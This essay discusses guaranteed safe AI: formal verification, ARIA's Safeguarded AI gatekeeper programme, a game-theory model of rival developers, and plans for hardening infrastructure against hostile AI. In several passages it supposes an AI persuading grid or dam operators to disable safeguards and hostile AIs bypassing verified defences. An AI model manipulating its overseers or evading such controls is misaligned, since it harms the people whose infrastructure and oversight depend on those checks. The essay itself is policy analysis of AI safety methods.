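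Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that although each verified application might be narrow, engineers could use the same method to produce thousands of them, which together would cover power grids, supply chains and much else. This answers the objection that bounded systems would be useless, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, since a thousand narrow systems could take over as many jobs as one general system.

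A narrow system can also be dangerous on its own. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon and needs only a model that is good at biology. The article acknowledges that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI. A ban on AGI would therefore reduce those risks but leave others, such as biological weapons, in place.

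Aguirre agrees that powerful tools would still be disruptive, but argues that people can govern them as they govern other powerful technologies. This is plausible for a biology model that stays on a company's servers, where staff can check who uses it, but much less plausible for one that anyone can download.

In computer security, useful abilities can be hard to separate from dangerous ones. Ammann's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals cites two examples from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Both models are general, but a narrow programming tool would need much the same skill, because finding a flaw to fix it is very similar to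 finding one to exploit it. Programming, one of the most valuable uses of AI, is therefore a high-risk domain as Bounded AI's supporters use the term.

### Feasible in one place, important in another

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of safety methods, but he thinks its advocates claim too much. He was responding to an essay by Ammann that answered critics of guaranteed safe AI, including him. He says advocates show that the approach is feasible by choosing closed, well-understood domains that leave out natural language, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He admits that the two arguments often come from different people, but finds this no less frustrating. He also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers.

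For example, engineers may well be able to prove that an AI balances a power grid without causing a blackout. But people most fear an AI that could do things like talk a grid operator into switching off the safeguards, and nobody has a formal model of the operator.

Ammann has worked on ARIA's programme since before it began. She had already written in her essay that guaranteed safe AI would not address every AI risk and belonged in a portfolio with other methods. She thinks it suits AI that is too capable for people to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover new physics. Such an AI would work on well-understood problems inside a secure container, not as a chatbot. She thinks the approach could still matter a great deal by protecting critical infrastructure, which would limit the damage that criminals or other AIs could do.

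So the two agree about the portfolio and about chatbots. Her position survives the charge as long as advocates consistently make the smaller claim. A method that can secure a power grid is worth having, but it gives us no reason to think a general assistant is safer. Another supporter described guaranteed safe AI as a few layers of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, and conceded that this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name.

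AI has since partly met the demand for a demonstration by producing the large proofs about file-handling libraries and Signal. The proofs are impressive, but they concern software, the closed domain where he was least sceptical. A reader who shared his doubts asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. That is a better question than whether it works at all, because rivals will accept a limit on AI only if they don't have to give up too much.

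### When would rivals accept a limit?

David Dalrymple tried to answer that question for ARIA. In early 2024 he wrote the first thesis of Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Ammann now directs. He wanted to use the most capable AI to help build a guard, which he called a gatekeeper. The AI would help experts write a mathematical model of a task, search for proofs about it, and train a controller simple enough to verify. ARIA would demonstrate the method in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid.

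The demonstration was supposed to lead to a global agreement that countries and companies would use the most powerful AI only behind guards until the world was defended well enough to survive a hostile AI. Dalrymple thought they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and if guarded AI meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

The reasoning comes from a simple game with two players. Let T be the number of years that the limits last, and let r be the fraction of normal returns that guarded AI earns in those years. Money later is worth less than money now, so each year's returns count for γ times as much as the previous year's, where γ = 1/1.0533. The fraction of total value that the players keep is then

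α = r(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

The players keep 66% of the value if the limits last 10 years and guarded AI earns 16.9% of normal returns, but only 23% if the limits last 30 years and guarded AI earns 3% of normal returns.

Some invented figures show how this affects their choice. Suppose unguarded AI ends in disaster half the time, and guarded AI 5% of the time. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and winning a race with unguarded AI is worth 1 if there is no disaster. The loser of such a race gets 0.2. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win, and if only one races, it wins. With α at 66%, one side can expect the following:

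| Its choice | If the rival uses guards | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Use guards | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Each side does better by matching its rival, whether the rival uses guards or races, so an agreement to use guards would hold. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. With α at 23%, the 0.63 falls to 0.22. Both sides would then rather race each other than both use guards, so they would have no reason to make an agreement.

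The game shows why usefulness matters for safety but isn't enough. Even in the favourable case, each side has to trust that the other is using guards. Dalrymple's model also has only two players, and an agreement between two leading developers would not bind a third close behind them.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a new non-profit team to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, but it cancelled the competition for the funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. ARIA moved the money to open-source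 tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

It then dropped the planned call for demonstrations in areas such as power grids. The demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme page that Ammann's team maintains, rapid progress had "falsified" the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI (AI with both peaceful and harmful uses) might stay out of open circulation. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

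In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still lists power grids, medical devices and supply chains as possible later uses.

ARIA's experience is much better evidence about adoption than about whether gatekeepers work, because the agency cancelled the demonstrations that would have tested them. The people running the programme had strong reasons to hope for an agreement, yet they stopped planning for one within about two years. They kept the part of the plan in which guarded AI would help defend the world against hostile AI, which Dalrymple had always wanted, but dropped the period in which everyone would hold back while those defences were built.

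The new plan allocates £20 million to cybersecurity. ARIA wants to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify important security software. A separate team will get £2 million to £3 million to try to break what they build. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack, and one week to review the results and choose a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole process, so they will know exactly what each proof assumes. As of November 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the teams.

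Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first project. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals along dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

The British government is spending more on the same problem. The October budget includes £130 million for AI cyber defence, part of a package of more than £600 million (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The package also includes £120 million more for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to guard against biological threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Resilience is a broader aim than proof, and governments can also pursue it with better monitoring, faster repairs and more staff.

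### Hardening the world instead of the AI

Attackers usually have an advantage in computer security because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. In a call for proposals, Ammann argues that this advantage results from how people write software, and that proof could reverse it. An attacker on a network can only send bits. If engineers have specified what a program may do and proved that no sequence of bits makes it do anything else, the attacker has no flaw to exploit. This depends on the specification and the hardware, so Ammann also asks for proofs that cover the compiled program and eventually the chip.

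Another advantage of hardening over limits on AI, and perhaps a more important one, is that it can start without an agreement, because each step is useful by itself. A waterworks that installs a verified firewall is safer even if no other waterworks does the same, whereas a limit on AI does little if one determined developer ignores it.

Omohundro wants to take it much further. An online essay on his work with Tegmark, also called *Provably Safe AI*, describes a plan in which AI would replace software with verified versions, then do the same for hardware, and then for social mechanisms such as money, contracts and voting. The main tool is a "provable contract", which The Decoder, a technology news site, describes as secure hardware that allows only actions that comply with a formal specification. This hardware would protect a machine from everyone, including AIs whose makers never agreed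 to any limits.

In *Provably safe systems*, he and Tegmark imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, spread it with drones and publicise the attack with automated accounts. Guards could stop them at several points:

- Chip factories would sell AI chips only with built-in safety checks.
- Data centres would run only certified AI programs.
- Design software would refuse to produce anything without a proof that it was safe for humans.
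- DNA synthesis machines and drones would each demand a proof before operating.
- Social media would demand proof that an account belonged to a human.

The plan is strong because defenders need to stop the terrorists at only one stage. But a few gaps can defeat the defense at any given stage. If 990 of the world's 1,000 suitable synthesis machines have guards, the terrorists will use one of the other ten. A firewall protects its owner, but a guard on a synthesis machine protects everybody else, and only if nearly every owner has one. For biology, therefore, hardening brings back the problem of universal adoption that it seemed to avoid.

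Omohundro answers that provable hardware can bind several parties at once. In the game above, each side feared using guards while the other raced. Suppose both sides' chips will run large AI programs only while they keep receiving proof that the other side's chips are under the same limits. Then neither side can race while the other uses guards, so either both use guards or both race. With α at 66%, both would choose guards. They would still have to agree to install such chips, trust the factories that made them, and be sure that the other side had no secret supply of unrestricted chips.

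Omohundro also argues, in *Regulating AGI*, that liability will fail against an AI that can defeat computer security, hide its origin and act strategically. Victims can't sue if nobody can trace an attack to its source. This is a serious problem for Aguirre's third measure, but less so for his caps, which apply before any harm occurs.

A hostile AI could also bypass the hardened systems. The call for proposals explicitly excludes tricking people, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks such as a chip's power use. By its estimate, attacks that involve neither tricking people nor tampering with suppliers account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. Even perfect software would leave the other 60 to 70%, and probably more, because attackers who could no longer break in would switch to other methods.

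Supporters reply that a smaller attack surface still helps, because defenders could concentrate their limited staff on what remained. Better security would also make it harder for someone to steal a powerful AI from a company that was using it carefully and then run it without any guard. Both points hold even if hardening is incomplete.

People remain the hardest part of the infrastructure to secure. A provable contract can check that a command to open a dam's gates carries the manager's valid signature, but not whether an AI persuaded the manager to sign.
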